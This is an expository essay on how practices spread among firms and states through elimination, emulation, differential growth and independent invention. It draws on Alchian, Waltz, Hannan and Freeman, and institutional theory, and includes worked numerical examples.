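# Elimination and emulation in competition among states and firms

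## What elimination and emulation mean

Elimination and emulation are two ways competition changes a population of states or firms. Under elimination, the members that do badly disappear, and their methods disappear with them. Under emulation, they survive by adopting the methods of others. Scholars of international relations, economics and organizations have long disagreed about how much change comes from each, and the same question now arises about the companies and governments competing over artificial intelligence. A population that improves only through elimination has to keep losing members, while one whose members copy one another can change quickly without losing any, though they can also copy a mistake.

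### Four ways for a practice to spread

A practice is anything a state or firm routinely does but could do differently, such as conscripting soldiers, maintaining a central bank, or keeping accounts by a particular method. The share of states or firms that follow a practice can rise in at least four ways.

*Elimination* means that a state or firm ceases to exist as an independent unit. Its practices disappear with it unless others also use them, so a practice can outlast the state that made it famous. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, gives the example of modern nationalism, which helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany copied it, and a unified, nationalistic Germany then eclipsed France.

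*Emulation* means that a surviving state or firm adopts a practice because others have it, whatever its motive. Kenneth Waltz, who founded the neorealist school of international relations, called this "socialization" and paired it with "competition", his word for the elimination of the unfit. Students of public policy use "emulation" more narrowly. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, distinguish learning (policy makers respond to the success or failure of a policy elsewhere), competition (they respond to the policies of rivals for the same resources) and emulation (they respond to what seems appropriate). All three are emulation in the broad sense, since the adopter acts because of what others have done.

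In *differential growth*, the units that have the practice grow relative to those that lack it, so the practice governs more of what the population does. No unit has to die or copy another. Biologists usually measure how common a trait is by counting the organisms that carry it, but Rendall points out that for firms and states, the carrier's size also matters. Corner shops outnumber Walmart stores, for example, but the giant chains shape the market.

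*Independent invention* means adopting something without reference to anyone else. Two firms may face the same problem and solve it the same way, or a machine may become cheap enough that everybody buys one in the same year.

Emulation and independent invention change a unit that continues to exist, and together they make up *within-unit change*. Elimination and differential growth are forms of *selection*, which changes the make-up of the population but not the properties of its members. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) distinguishes selection in much the same way from learning and experiment, because learning and experiment alter the members while the population stays constant.

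### One hundred firms

An industry has 100 firms of equal size, 20 of which use some practice. Some years later, the practice has a share of 50%. If no firm has entered or switched, 60 of the 80 non-users must have failed, leaving 20 users and 20 non-users. If new firms that all use the practice have replaced the failed ones, only 30 non-users need to have failed. If no firm has failed or entered, 30 non-users must have adopted the practice. If no firm has failed, entered or switched, users are still 20% of firms, but they produce half the output once they have grown fourfold relative to the rest. This takes about ten years if they grow 15% a year faster.

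| Route to 50% | Firms at the end | Users by headcount | Users by output | What a list of named firms shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 non-users fail, no replacement | 40 | 50% | 50% | 60 names gone |
| 30 non-users fail, 30 users enter | 100 | 50% | 50% | 30 names gone, 30 new |
| 30 non-users convert | 100 | 50% | 50% | Same names, 30 with a new practice |
| Users grow fourfold relative to non-users | 100 | 20% | 50% | Same names and practices, different sizes |

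(The output column assumes that firms keep their original size except in the last row, and that entrants arrive at that size.)

Let *d* be the number of failures among non-users, *e* the number of entrants that use the practice, and *c* the number of conversions. For any mixture of the three, users and non-users are equal in number when *d* + *e* + 2*c* = 60. A conversion counts double because it both adds a user and removes a non-user.

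Mixtures are probably the normal case, and they raise the question of how much credit each process deserves. George Price, a population geneticist whose definition of selection Hodgson and Knudsen adopt, devised an equation that divides it up:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) / mean *w*

Here *z* is 1 for a firm that uses the practice and 0 for one that does not. *w* is the firm's later size as a multiple of its original size, so it is 0 if the firm fails, 1 if it survives at its old size, and 4 if it quadruples. Cov is the covariance and E is the average over all the original firms. The covariance term measures selection, which is whether users have a higher average *w* than non-users. The other term measures change within the firms that survive.

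With 60 failures, the mean of *w* is 0.4 and the covariance is 0.12, so selection accounts for 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30, the whole rise from 20% to 50%. When users quadruple, the covariance is 0.48 and the mean is 1.6, which again gives 0.30. With 30 conversions, the covariance is zero and all 30 points come from change inside firms. If 20 non-users fail without replacement while 20 others convert, the industry ends with 40 users among 80 firms, the same 50%, but selection supplies only 5 points of the rise and conversion supplies the other 25. Counting events would give the two processes equal credit, because as many firms failed as converted.

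Entrants are harder to classify, because the answer depends on where the 30 new firms that use the practice got it. In *Understanding Organizational Evolution*, Hodgson distinguishes spin-offs, in which an existing firm gives rise to a new one that carries some of its ways of working, from diffusion, in which one existing firm copies another. He adds that case studies suggest faithful copying is often harder through diffusion. If all 30 entrants are spin-offs from firms that use the practice, the rise counts as selection in Price's equation. But an entrant whose founders saw the practice at work in a rival has copied it, as a converting firm would, and a table of entries and exits doesn't show the copying.

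### Telling the routes apart

Knowing the industry-wide percentage at two dates is not enough to tell these histories apart. We can distinguish most of the histories if we have a list of the firms at both dates, with each firm's name, size and practice, as the last column of the table shows. Two problems remain even with a perfect list.

More non-users than users failed, but this does not prove that they failed because they lacked the practice. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a reindeer herd that becomes faster on average when a wolverine catches its slowest members. If an avalanche happened to bury the same animals, the herd's average speed would rise by the same amount, even though speed had nothing to do with which animals died. Biologists call the pattern of unequal survival "sorting", and use "selection" only when they can name the cause. For the 100 firms, we would need to check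 whether non-users failed more often than users of the same age, debt and location, because the non-users may simply have been the old firms in a declining region.

The conversions pose a different problem, since a firm that copied and a firm that worked the thing out for itself look identical on the list. The same problem arises with governments. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) model governments that try policies without knowing their benefits in advance. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other it also learns from other governments' experiments. The two versions produce such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for policy diffusion could have come from governments acting alone. According to Desmarais and colleagues (2014), more recent research on the American states treats the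 spread of policy as a mixture of independent adoption and emulation between pairs of states. Even where copying is certain, its motive may be unclear. Gilardi (2010) judged that the evidence usually could not distinguish among competition, learning and social emulation.

Copying is more likely if adopters had contact with earlier users, waited to see those users' results, or reproduced accidental details that serve no purpose, such as a drafting error in a clause. If many unconnected firms adopt a practice right after the equipment for it falls in price, that suggests independent invention. None of these signs is conclusive alone.

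### Blind and deliberate change

The contrast between elimination and emulation is separate from the contrast between blind and deliberate change. Change in a practice is deliberate when somebody brings it about because of what they expect the practice to do, and blind otherwise. People often confuse the two contrasts because bankruptcy seems to happen to firms, while copying is something they do.

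| | Blind | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Elimination** | Firms go bankrupt one by one, and those without the practice go more often. Nobody arranged it. | A company compares its branches and closes the weak ones. |
| **Emulation** | Firms copy one another without knowing what works. | A firm studies a rival's results, works out which method produced them and adopts it. |

"Blind" means that nobody intended the effect on the practice, even if the people involved were thinking hard. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that managers' choices lead to most bankruptcies, though nobody need have chosen the pattern of survival across an industry. The economist Stephen Enke, whom Rendall quotes, compared surviving entrepreneurs to houseflies that happen to be indoors on a cold night while equally clever flies die outside. Armen Alchian had already built an economic argument on this idea in 1950. Conquest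 can also belong in this cell. A conqueror destroys a neighbor on purpose, but if he chose it for its harbors and it happened to lack conscription, the resulting spread of conscription is blind.

When the overall result comes from one decision, some writers call the process "artificial selection", the term for what a breeder does with pigeons or cattle. A company that closes its weak branches selects in the same way. Hodgson and Knudsen object to treating artificial selection as the opposite of Darwinian selection, because Darwin used breeding to explain how natural selection works.

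Some cases don't fit neatly in either column. Hodgson describes a policy at the chip maker Intel called "Copy Exactly", under which a new factory reproduced everything at the development plant, including the suppliers, the plumbing and the training methods. The decision to copy was deliberate, but such a policy is useful because no one needs to know which of the copied details matter.

Neither column guarantees improvement. Hodgson and Knudsen note that selection would still occur if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms, and a company that ranks its branches by a bad measure will close good ones. The columns differ in where someone who dislikes the result could intervene. Deliberate change is decided on by someone, whom argument, law or better information might influence. When change is blind, persuading any single participant may achieve little, and one would have to alter the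 conditions under which firms fail or copy.

### "Darwinian" and "Lamarckian"

Writers on organizations often call elimination "Darwinian" and learning "Lamarckian". The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck held that living things pass on to their offspring traits they acquire during life. A firm that picks up a better method and keeps it seems to fit that description. In this usage, Michael Hannan and John Freeman are Darwinians because they hold that organizations have little ability to adapt and that industries change mainly through selection. Writers who think adaptation matters more are Lamarckians.

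Readers of this literature need to recognize the labels but can't rely on them. Hodgson points out that Darwin thought acquired characters could be inherited, allowed for intention, and never described evolution as blind. "Lamarckian" is also ambiguous. It can mean that acquired characters pass to offspring, that evolution tends toward complexity, or that will guides adaptation. People who apply it to firms often shift from the first meaning to the third.

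Copying between firms fits the label "Lamarckian" badly. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Dismantling Lamarckism*, argue that Lamarckian inheritance requires a change in the body to be written into the instructions (in biology, the genes) that offspring receive. In a firm, the nearest thing to such instructions is a routine, a sequence of actions that a team can repeat. When one firm copies another's routine, the instructions pass directly between them, which resembles infection. Hodgson gives the example of a dog that passes its fleas to another dog, which no one would call inheritance. Hodgson and Knudsen add that if offspring inherited every acquired trait, they would inherit the harmful ones too, so newborn giraffes would get their parents' rheumatism as well as their long necks. Something has to filter the useful from the harmful, and copying alone does not do this. A firm that imitates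 a successful rival wholesale also takes on its bad habits, unless its own judgment or later failures in the market remove them.

Stoelhorst and Huizing (2005), in *Organizational Learning as Evolution*, conclude that the debate is misconstrued because adaptation and selection are manifestations of one Darwinian process. That may be true at a high enough level of abstraction, but the relative weight of the two still matters in practice. Hodgson, who shares their general framework, regards that weight as a matter for empirical inquiry, and he seems right. A government rescue of failing firms would have prevented the change in an industry that changed through 60 bankruptcies, but not in one that changed through 30 conversions. A caution from Levitt and March (1988) is harder to dismiss. They write that learning is so intertwined with bargaining, choice and selection that theoretical distinctions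 among them are at times artificial. For example, a firm that copies its rival to avoid bankruptcy changes from within, but does so because of the threat of elimination.

### Which unit to count

Whether an event is elimination or within-unit change depends on what one counts as a unit. If an oil company closes 100 old filling stations and opens 100 of a newer type, the old stations have been eliminated and replaced, but the company has survived and changed its practice. Usher and Evans (1996) studied gasoline retailing at both levels in *Life and Death Along Gasoline Alley*. They found that Darwinian processes among the outlets could produce Lamarckian adaptation by the parent company, which purposely replicated the forms that succeeded.

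States have the same layers. When a government abolishes a ministry and founds another on a foreign model, it eliminates an organization, but the state as a whole emulates. A merger can do the reverse, eliminating a firm while its parts emulate. When one firm buys another and imposes its methods, the acquired firm disappears from the list of firms, though its factories and most of its staff may remain and work in a new way.

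One can also count the routines themselves, as Hodgson does. He says that selection, in the technical sense, has favored a firm whose routines others copy, because its routines have left more copies. Someone who counts firms would call the same events emulation. The two descriptions are compatible, but a claim such as "most of the change came from selection" has no definite meaning until we know which unit is being counted.

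## The view that competition removes losers

In the second quarter of the twentieth century, economists gathered evidence against the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. Several people usually shared in each decision, managers had goals besides profit, and some critics doubted that a firm could calculate its marginal costs and revenues. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) accepted most of this criticism but argued that economists could keep their tools. His reason was that firms that lose money disappear whatever their owners intended, and the survivors will look well adapted even if none of them calculated anything.

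### Profit as the test

Alchian starts from uncertainty. A manager might have to choose between a project that will probably earn $10 million but may lose $5 million, and one that will earn between $2 million and $4 million. Nobody can say in advance which one "maximizes profit", because each has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. The manager may prefer one range to the other, and it will be clear afterward which choice paid more, but she can't decide between them just by aiming to maximize profit. Alchian took this point from the economist Gerhard Tintner and thought it the only really damaging attack on the textbook theory.

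A firm can stay in business without maximizing anything, however, as long as it takes in more than it spends. If it keeps making losses, it runs out of money. Alchian's criterion is therefore *realized positive profits*, which is a lower bar than maximum profits. It is also a relative one, since a firm has to beat only its actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," he writes. It also doesn't matter how the firm made its profits. The more uncertain the world, the more likely they are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of to careful people who gather facts.

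Alchian removes all thought from the model to show how much this test can do by itself. Thousands of travelers set out from Chicago on randomly chosen roads, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although no traveler knows. The travelers still driving were lucky, though we might call them wise or foresighted. If the gasoline then moves to another road, stranded travelers there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed course. Alchian describes this as the environment "adopting" the survivors, in contrast to survivors adapting to the environment.

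Alchian uses an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show that a firm could last for generations by luck alone. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. By Alchian's figures, a hundred-odd pairs will still be playing after ten years, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, a dozen or so will be playing after a thousand years. (The standard formula gives about 80 and 8.) The chance that a pair is still playing falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so a game a hundred times as long leaves a tenth as many pairs. A company's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management until we know how many companies started when it did, and how much and how often they took risks.

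This view lets the economist predict how the population of firms will change. Suppose real wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire truthfully says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labor for each unit of capital now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls as the textbook predicts. In Price's equation, this whole change is in the covariance term. A critic who took the businessmen's answers as proof that the standard theory of labor demand is wrong would therefore be mistaken.

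Alchian did not think that real businessmen behave like his travelers, and he adds purposeful behavior in the last part of the article. Managers who can't calculate the best price copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which is how he explains conventional markups and "proper" advertising policy. Some copy badly, and sometimes a mistake is an improvement that others then copy.

Managers also use trial and error, but Alchian is pessimistic about it. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of its own rock, but it may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to go down first. When market conditions keep changing, a firm can't tell whether its last change was an improvement, and trial and error "becomes survival or death". The founding text of the elimination view therefore already includes some emulation. Alchian lists imitation, innovation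 and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

### From surviving to maximizing

Alchian was wary of claiming that competition leads firms to the best possible behavior, because it can only select among the things firms actually try, and perhaps nobody has tried the best one. Stephen Enke went further, writing that economists can sometimes predict what a whole industry will do "as if" all its firms knew how to earn the most they could in the long run.

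In 1953 Milton Friedman used the same reasoning to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. In a passage that Blume and Easley (2002) quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, he argued that a business that acts, for whatever reason, as a rational and informed profit maximizer would will prosper and acquire resources to expand. One that doesn't will lose resources and can last only if outsiders supply more. Friedman concluded that economists may accept profit maximization because it sums up the conditions for survival, even if they don't believe that anyone in the firm is maximizing.

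Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's. A mediocre firm that is the best in its industry passes Alchian's test but does not fit Friedman's summary. The economist Tjalling Koopmans also objected, arguing that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximization, economists should put selection itself into their theories rather than maximization, which selection implies only in certain circumstances.

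Blume and Easley did roughly what Koopmans asked. In their basic model, each firm has a single owner, cannot borrow, and grows only by reinvesting its earnings. Firms that maximize profit drive out the others if owners are equally patient and the maximizers consistently earn more on what they invest. But survival depends on the return multiplied by the weight the owner gives to the future, so a patient owner can win with a worse firm. For example, an owner who values next year's consumption at 96% of this year's and earns 4% on the last dollar he reinvests scores 0.96 × 1.04 = 0.998. An owner who values it at 90% and earns 8% scores only 0.972, and his firm shrinks relative to the other because he spends too much of what it makes. Even after only maximizers remain, prices and output may keep cycling, and the economy may produce less than it could.

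Friedman's qualification about outside resources matters once firms can raise capital. Investors who misjudge which firms are profitable may keep funding unprofitable ones. Blume and Easley give examples in which these investors grow richer over time, so the unprofitable firms never close.

A different problem arises when firms are large enough to affect one another. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer considers a "spiteful" firm that gives up some profit in a way that costs its rivals more. The firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but still more likely to survive than its rivals. Such an industry could end up full of spiteful firms. These results seriously weaken Friedman's claim but do much less damage to Alchian's, since one can believe that competition removes losers without believing that the winners are good in absolute terms.

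### Why organizations stay as they are

Sidney Winter, an economist who later developed an evolutionary theory of the firm with Richard Nelson, raised a problem that does affect Alchian's argument. Failure can improve a population only if the survivors keep doing whatever saved them. Alchian's travelers meet this condition only because each of them stays on the same road. Suppose 1,000 firms each use one of two methods, half of them use the wrong one, and every firm using the wrong one fails within the year. If firms keep their methods, 500 remain after a year, all using the right one. If each firm instead chooses its method by coin toss every January, 500 remain after one year, 250 after two and about 31 after five. About half of those 31 will begin the next year with the wrong method, so the industry has lost 97% of its firms without improving its methods.

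One possible reply is that good methods persist through imitation, as Alchian said. Winter doubted that this was enough, since a firm that succeeded without knowing why cannot tell others exactly what to copy. Accepting the reply also means giving up much of the view that competition works by removing losers, because an industry that relies on imitation does not change by elimination alone.

Anyone who thinks competition works mainly by elimination has to show that organizations stick to what they do. The sociologists Hannan and Freeman gave reasons to think so in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), though they were challenging the dominant view in their own field, that organizations adapt to their surroundings, and not responding to Winter. They argued that inertial pressures on organizational structure are strong, and that researchers should therefore apply models of competition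 and selection to whole populations of organizations.

At first this inertia was a premise. In 1984, as Hannan, in *Research*, an overview of his own work, recounts, he and Freeman derived it as a theorem. Their reasoning, which Kelly and Amburgey (1991) set out as a causal diagram, runs roughly as follows:

1. Customers, investors and regulators favor organizations that are reliable (they deliver the same quality each time) and accountable (they can document how they did it). A clinic, for example, has to be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment.
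2. An organization can manage this only if its structure is reproducible, meaning much the same tomorrow as today. Formal goals and standardized routines make it so.
3. Those goals and routines are also what make the organization hard to change. Selection for reliability therefore favors *structural inertia*.
4. An organization that tries to change its core anyway puts its reliability at risk, and becomes more likely to fail.

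The "core" includes the organization's mission, its lines of authority and its basic technology. A firm can change its suppliers or repaint its shops without contradicting the theory. Inertia is also relative to how fast the surroundings change, so an organization that reforms itself every ten years is inert if its market changes every two. On this account, inertia is a side effect of the qualities that helped the organization survive, so it is hard to remove by hiring better managers.

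In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved a later version, in which the median level of inertia rises over time in a population with no new entrants. This can happen without any organization growing more rigid. For example, a population might start with 60 flexible organizations, 10% of which fail each year, and 40 rigid ones, 5% of which fail each year. After ten years, about 21 flexible and 24 rigid organizations remain, so the median organization is now rigid. In their model, the effect is stronger when organizations are intricate and hard to see into, presumably because people who start a change then have less idea where it will lead.

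The theory also suggests that organizations fail less often as they age and their routines settle. Hannan, Freeman and a colleague found this pattern in 1983, and many later studies found it too. But in 1994 Hannan and two other colleagues showed that the pattern reverses after controlling for how organizations' size changes with age, so the older ones may have lasted because they were large.

If the inertia theory is right, a population of organizations changes mainly because new ones appear and old ones fail. So Hannan, in his most extensive line of research, studied how the number of organizations in a population affects the rates of founding and failure.

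### States that fall by the wayside

Scholars of international relations faced the same difficulty about two decades after economists did. Realists explain world politics through states' competition for power or security, but by the 1970s a growing number of their colleagues doubted that governments were unitary or rational enough for such explanations to work. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz avoided the problem in the same way as Alchian. Rendall traces the argument back to Alchian, Enke and Friedman, and finds it remarkable that Waltz cites none of them.

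Waltz compares states to firms in a market. Firms may "blunder along", he observes, and leave the market to sort out those that happen to operate intelligently. States likewise compete with no authority above them, and some of them, through skill or luck, follow policies that suit this condition. They put expedience before ideology, limit their dependence on other states, and avoid cooperation from which their partners would gain more. These states tend to survive and prosper, while others "fall by the wayside", so the prudent policies come to predominate. (Socialization was his second mechanism.)

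This view spared Waltz from having to assume that governments are rational. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) quotes him: "The theory requires no assumptions of rationality." He also didn't need the older realist idea that states are selfish because human nature is. In 416 BC the people of Melos, a small island, refused to submit to Athens although they had no real hope of winning. Rendall points out that their defiance is an anomaly for anyone who thinks that states rationally maximize their security. Waltz expects only that imprudence will be punished, as it was when the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved the rest of the population.

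Mearsheimer, himself a realist, thinks Waltz gave up too much explanatory power by allowing that states often act foolishly. Waltz accepted that his theory couldn't explain what any particular state does, and that this would take a separate theory of foreign policy. He claimed only to explain outcomes, such as the repeated formation of balances of power. Mearsheimer replies that outcomes depend largely on what the great powers do, so a theory that can't predict their behavior is unlikely to predict the results. A defender of Waltz could point to Alchian's wage example, where the economist predicts the industry's average without predicting any single firm. But that defense is weaker for states, because an industry may have thousands of firms, whose oddities cancel out, while there are seldom more than a handful of great powers, so one reckless state can greatly distort the average.

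Mearsheimer lists Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany as great powers that sought regional hegemony, a pursuit Waltz regarded as self-defeating. All were defeated, as Waltz would expect. Yet France, Germany and Japan still exist, so even very large mistakes need not eliminate a state permanently.

### Whether enough losers die

Edith Penrose had made a similar point about firms in 1952. Darwin's argument depends on organisms producing more young than their surroundings can support, so that some must die. Penrose saw "nothing in the reproductive processes of firms" that would guarantee such a surplus. She also did not think real-world competition was so intense that only the best-adapted firms could survive. If demand grows faster than new firms appear, good, mediocre and bad firms may all make money.

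The best answer is that firms can be crowded out even if no new ones enter. An efficient firm that doubles its output takes as many customers from its rivals as a new firm of the same size would, and Friedman's version of the argument already includes the expansion of successful firms. Alchian's test also requires only that some firms make losses, not that all but the best do. Still, Penrose was right that competitive pressure varies from market to market and that nobody can assume it is high. Winter also held that selection has limited force where competition is weak.

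Rendall notes that the objection is more serious for states because far fewer of them die. Waltz acknowledged this and replied that the same holds in an oligopoly, a market with a few large firms. Such firms seldom go bankrupt, but "their fortunes nevertheless rise and fall", and the fittest more often reach the top and stay there. This reply seems fair, but it replaces elimination with differential growth. A state that loses its rank but stays independent keeps its practices and has time to reform them.

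### How fast elimination can work

Suppose half the firms in an industry use a better practice, and any new firms have the same mix of practices as the survivors. If 6% of non-users and 4% of users fail each year, the practice will take about 104 years to reach 90% of firms. If the rates are 9% and 1%, the same 5% of all firms fail in the first year, but the practice reaches 90% in only 26 years. If no firm fails and 3% of non-users switch to the practice each year, it takes 53 years.

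Anyone who thinks that elimination explains most of the change in a population must therefore accept three claims about that population. The first is that its members die often. If the death rate in either of the first two cases were a tenth as high, the rise would take more than ten times as long.

The second is that poor performers are more likely to die, which accounts for the difference between the 26 years and the 104. A list of long-lived firms or states can't establish this by itself, for the reason illustrated by Borel's example of the coin-tossers.

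The third claim is Hannan and Freeman's argument that survivors change slowly. A low rate of conversion is enough to overturn it. If 3% of the surviving non-users in the 104-year industry also adopted the practice each year, conversions would at first spread it nearly three times as fast as failures do.

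## The view that rivals copy winners

Conversions spread a practice quickly only if survivors notice what others do and have some reason to follow them. Theorists have proposed two main reasons. The first is fear of losing. A government expects defeat in the next war, or a manager expects to lose customers, unless they match a stronger rival. The second is a wish for acceptance. Lenders, regulators and foreign governments deal more readily with an organization that looks the way they think it should. Adopters copy others in either case and may have both motives, but the two motives lead to different predictions about whom they copy, when they do it, and whether copying improves their performance.

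### Copying from fear

Waltz's standard example is the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major powers of continental Europe soon copied its general staff, as did Japan. Britain and the United States did not, and Waltz attributed this to their distance from the main competition. He expected competing states' weapons and even their strategies to converge, because each state imitates its strongest and most inventive rival.

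Waltz thought the same pressure applied to diplomacy. The Bolsheviks who seized power in Russia in 1917 despised traditional diplomacy, and Leon Trotsky, their first foreign minister, expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and then close the office. But in 1922 Soviet diplomats attended an international conference at Genoa and signed a treaty with Germany at nearby Rapallo. He argued that even a state that rejects the usual conventions has to deal with states that follow them, and does badly if it stands out.

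Waltz used the terms "competition" and "socialization" loosely. In his book, the Prussian staff illustrates competition, and only the Soviet diplomats illustrate socialization. Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics*, takes socialization to mean rewards and punishments for conforming to social norms, and finds Waltz's account of both mechanisms underdeveloped. The looseness matters because a state that conforms to norms may be seeking acceptance more than strength, so the best-known theory of copying from fear already includes some copying for acceptance.

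The realist Barry Posen argued in 1993 that this fear helped to spread nationalism. In his account, the armies of revolutionary France could replace heavy losses and let men fight in loose order, out of their officers' sight, because many of the soldiers believed in the cause. Rivals that faced these mass armies needed similar soldiers, so their governments changed schools to teach young men to read and to think of themselves as members of a nation.

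In a 2007 book on the South American armies that rebuilt themselves on European models, João Resende-Santos predicted that states would copy sooner and on a larger scale the more threatened they were, and that they would choose as their model whichever army had proved itself in a major war.

Some threatened states copy late or not at all. Jeffrey Taliaferro explains these failures using neoclassical realism, which adds domestic politics to Waltz's theory. He argues that vulnerability gives a state reason to emulate the leading powers or to counter them with an innovation of its own, but that its ability to do so depends on how well its government can extract and mobilize resources from society. This capacity to mobilize resources depends in turn on the state's institutions, and on nationalism and ideology. A weak government may therefore be unable to copy a rival even when it knows exactly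 what to copy. A conscript army, for example, requires an accurate register of young men, taxes to feed them, and a way to prevent desertion.

Taliaferro illustrates the argument with six great powers over three centuries, including China and Japan. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can attribute a threatened state's copying to fear and its failure to copy to weakness. To avoid this, the researcher has to measure the government's capacity before finding out whether the state copied.

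### How a frightened firm searches

Nelson and Winter gave the fullest account of the same process among firms in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their firms follow routines and leave them alone while earnings are satisfactory. In their simulation of American economic growth, a firm starts to look for something better only when its return on capital drops below 16%. It may try variations on its present technique or look at what other firms use. It adopts what it finds only if it expects to earn more at current wages, and its estimate can be wrong. Profitable firms also expand, so selection operates alongside copying.

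When a firm in this simulation looks at others, the chance that it comes across a given technique equals that technique's share of the industry's output, so it is more likely to find common techniques, which may not be the best. Suppose that all firms are the same size, that 2% of them use a better technique, and that each year 30% of the rest look at one technique in use elsewhere. If they find the better technique in proportion to its share and always recognize it as better, it takes about 21 years to reach 90% of firms. It would take about seven years if every searching firm went straight to the better technique.

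Nelson and Winter make the second assumption in a different model, which covers industries that spend heavily on research. In that model, a firm that succeeds in imitating gets the best technique in use. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how easily outsiders can tell who is doing well and why. Outsiders can easily observe a price cut, but not how a rival organizes its laboratory, and a firm may spend years copying only the parts that visitors see.

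### Copying to be accepted

Sociologists had meanwhile found a reason to copy a practice even without believing it works. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) start by distinguishing an organization's formal structure (its departments, job titles, programs and stated policies) from what its staff do all day. Earlier theories explained formal structure as the best way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers kept finding organizations in which people broke the rules, nobody carried out decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. If the structure does so little to control the work, efficiency can't be the only reason for having it.

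Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations take much of their formal structure ready-made from outside. As psychologists develop theories of personnel selection and certify people to apply them, personnel departments appear in all sorts of organizations. Once research and development becomes a recognized activity with its own trained staff, companies come under pressure to have a unit for it. Meyer and Rowan call such shared prescriptions "myths". A myth in this sense may be sound, but organizations assume its value without checking its effects. Having the usual department shows responsibility and protects the organization against charges of negligence, even if the department achieves little.

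The prescribed structure may interfere with the work, however. Organizations then keep the structure on display while staff work as they think best, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers rely on confidence and good faith instead of inspecting the work. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts adoptions, because an organization can change its chart without changing its work.

Meyer and Rowan also hold that conforming organizations are more likely to survive, regardless of how well the practices work. The threat of elimination can therefore be part of why organizations copy for acceptance. A school might lose its funding for lacking a prescribed program even if its pupils learn as much as those at other schools. Such selection would make accepted structures common among schools whether or not they helped pupils learn.

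Hannan and Freeman had asked why there are so many kinds of organization, whereas DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations in the same field are so alike. Their title comes from Max Weber, who thought that competition among firms and among states had driven the spread of bureaucracy. They argue that the state and the professions have since replaced the market as the main cause of that spread. Competition can make organizations alike, as Hannan and Freeman said, but DiMaggio and Powell add three other pressures that do so.

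*Coercive* pressure on an organization comes from other organizations it depends on and from the expectations of the surrounding society. A manufacturer installs pollution controls because the law requires them. A neighborhood group that wanted to run itself by open meeting appoints a director because its donors want somebody to be accountable for the money. Some writers don't call the result emulation when the pressure leaves no choice. Taliaferro, for example, excludes the French military system that Napoleon imposed on his protectorates, but includes the selective adoption of Soviet methods by Egypt, Syria and Iraq after their defeat in 1967.

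*Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty. When managers don't know what works, or can't agree on what they are trying to achieve, they model their organization on one that seems successful or legitimate. DiMaggio and Powell describe a public television station that reorganized itself into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and some services were now duplicated. But the executives believed the change would persuade the companies they dealt with that the station had become more businesslike.

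*Normative* pressure comes from professions. Managers who took similar degrees, belong to the same associations and move among the same employers tend to see the same problems and propose the same solutions. A hospital that hires a new finance director may end up organizing its finance department the way her profession favors, even if nobody there has studied another hospital.

None of these pressures requires evidence that the practice improves performance. DiMaggio and Powell acknowledge that the first organizations to adopt an innovation usually hope to improve their performance, but once enough others have adopted it, adoption mainly brings legitimacy. They called the resulting similarity among organizations *isomorphism*. According to a later review, *Isomorphism Diffusion and Decoupling*, many researchers then treated isomorphism as a cause of diffusion, although DiMaggio and Powell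 had meant it as a result.

### The newly discovered island

Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997), in *World Society and the Nation-State*, applied this thinking to whole countries. They imagine the discovery of an unknown society on an unknown island, and argue that we could forecast much of what would follow without knowing its history or customs. The island would soon have a government with most of the usual ministries. Other states would then recognize it, it would join the United Nations, and hardly anyone would propose to colonize it. Economists would analyze its economy from a few standard tables, perhaps without visiting. It would have a census, a constitution that promised both economic growth and individual rights, and policies to protect children and the elderly.

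In this forecast, the island's government copies other states because membership requires filling in a form, and because advisers from international organizations arrive with models of what a state should have. It does not copy out of fear, since the island has no enemies. No single country needs to be the model. Meyer and colleagues think the island would find it much easier to adopt these structures than to operate them, since creating an education ministry is easier than building schools. They expect the government to respond to failed plans with more plans, and they say poor countries have acquired freeways that lead nowhere and national airlines that need heavy subsidies in this way.

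The island is a thought experiment, so it can't count as evidence, but Meyer and colleagues also offer real cases. The best concerns how countries divide up the years of school. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, wanted comparable enrollment figures, so they reported them for six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Many countries later organized their schools this way, generally without asking whether it suited them. The division is so arbitrary that its spread points to copying, and it offered these governments no obvious advantage over a rival.

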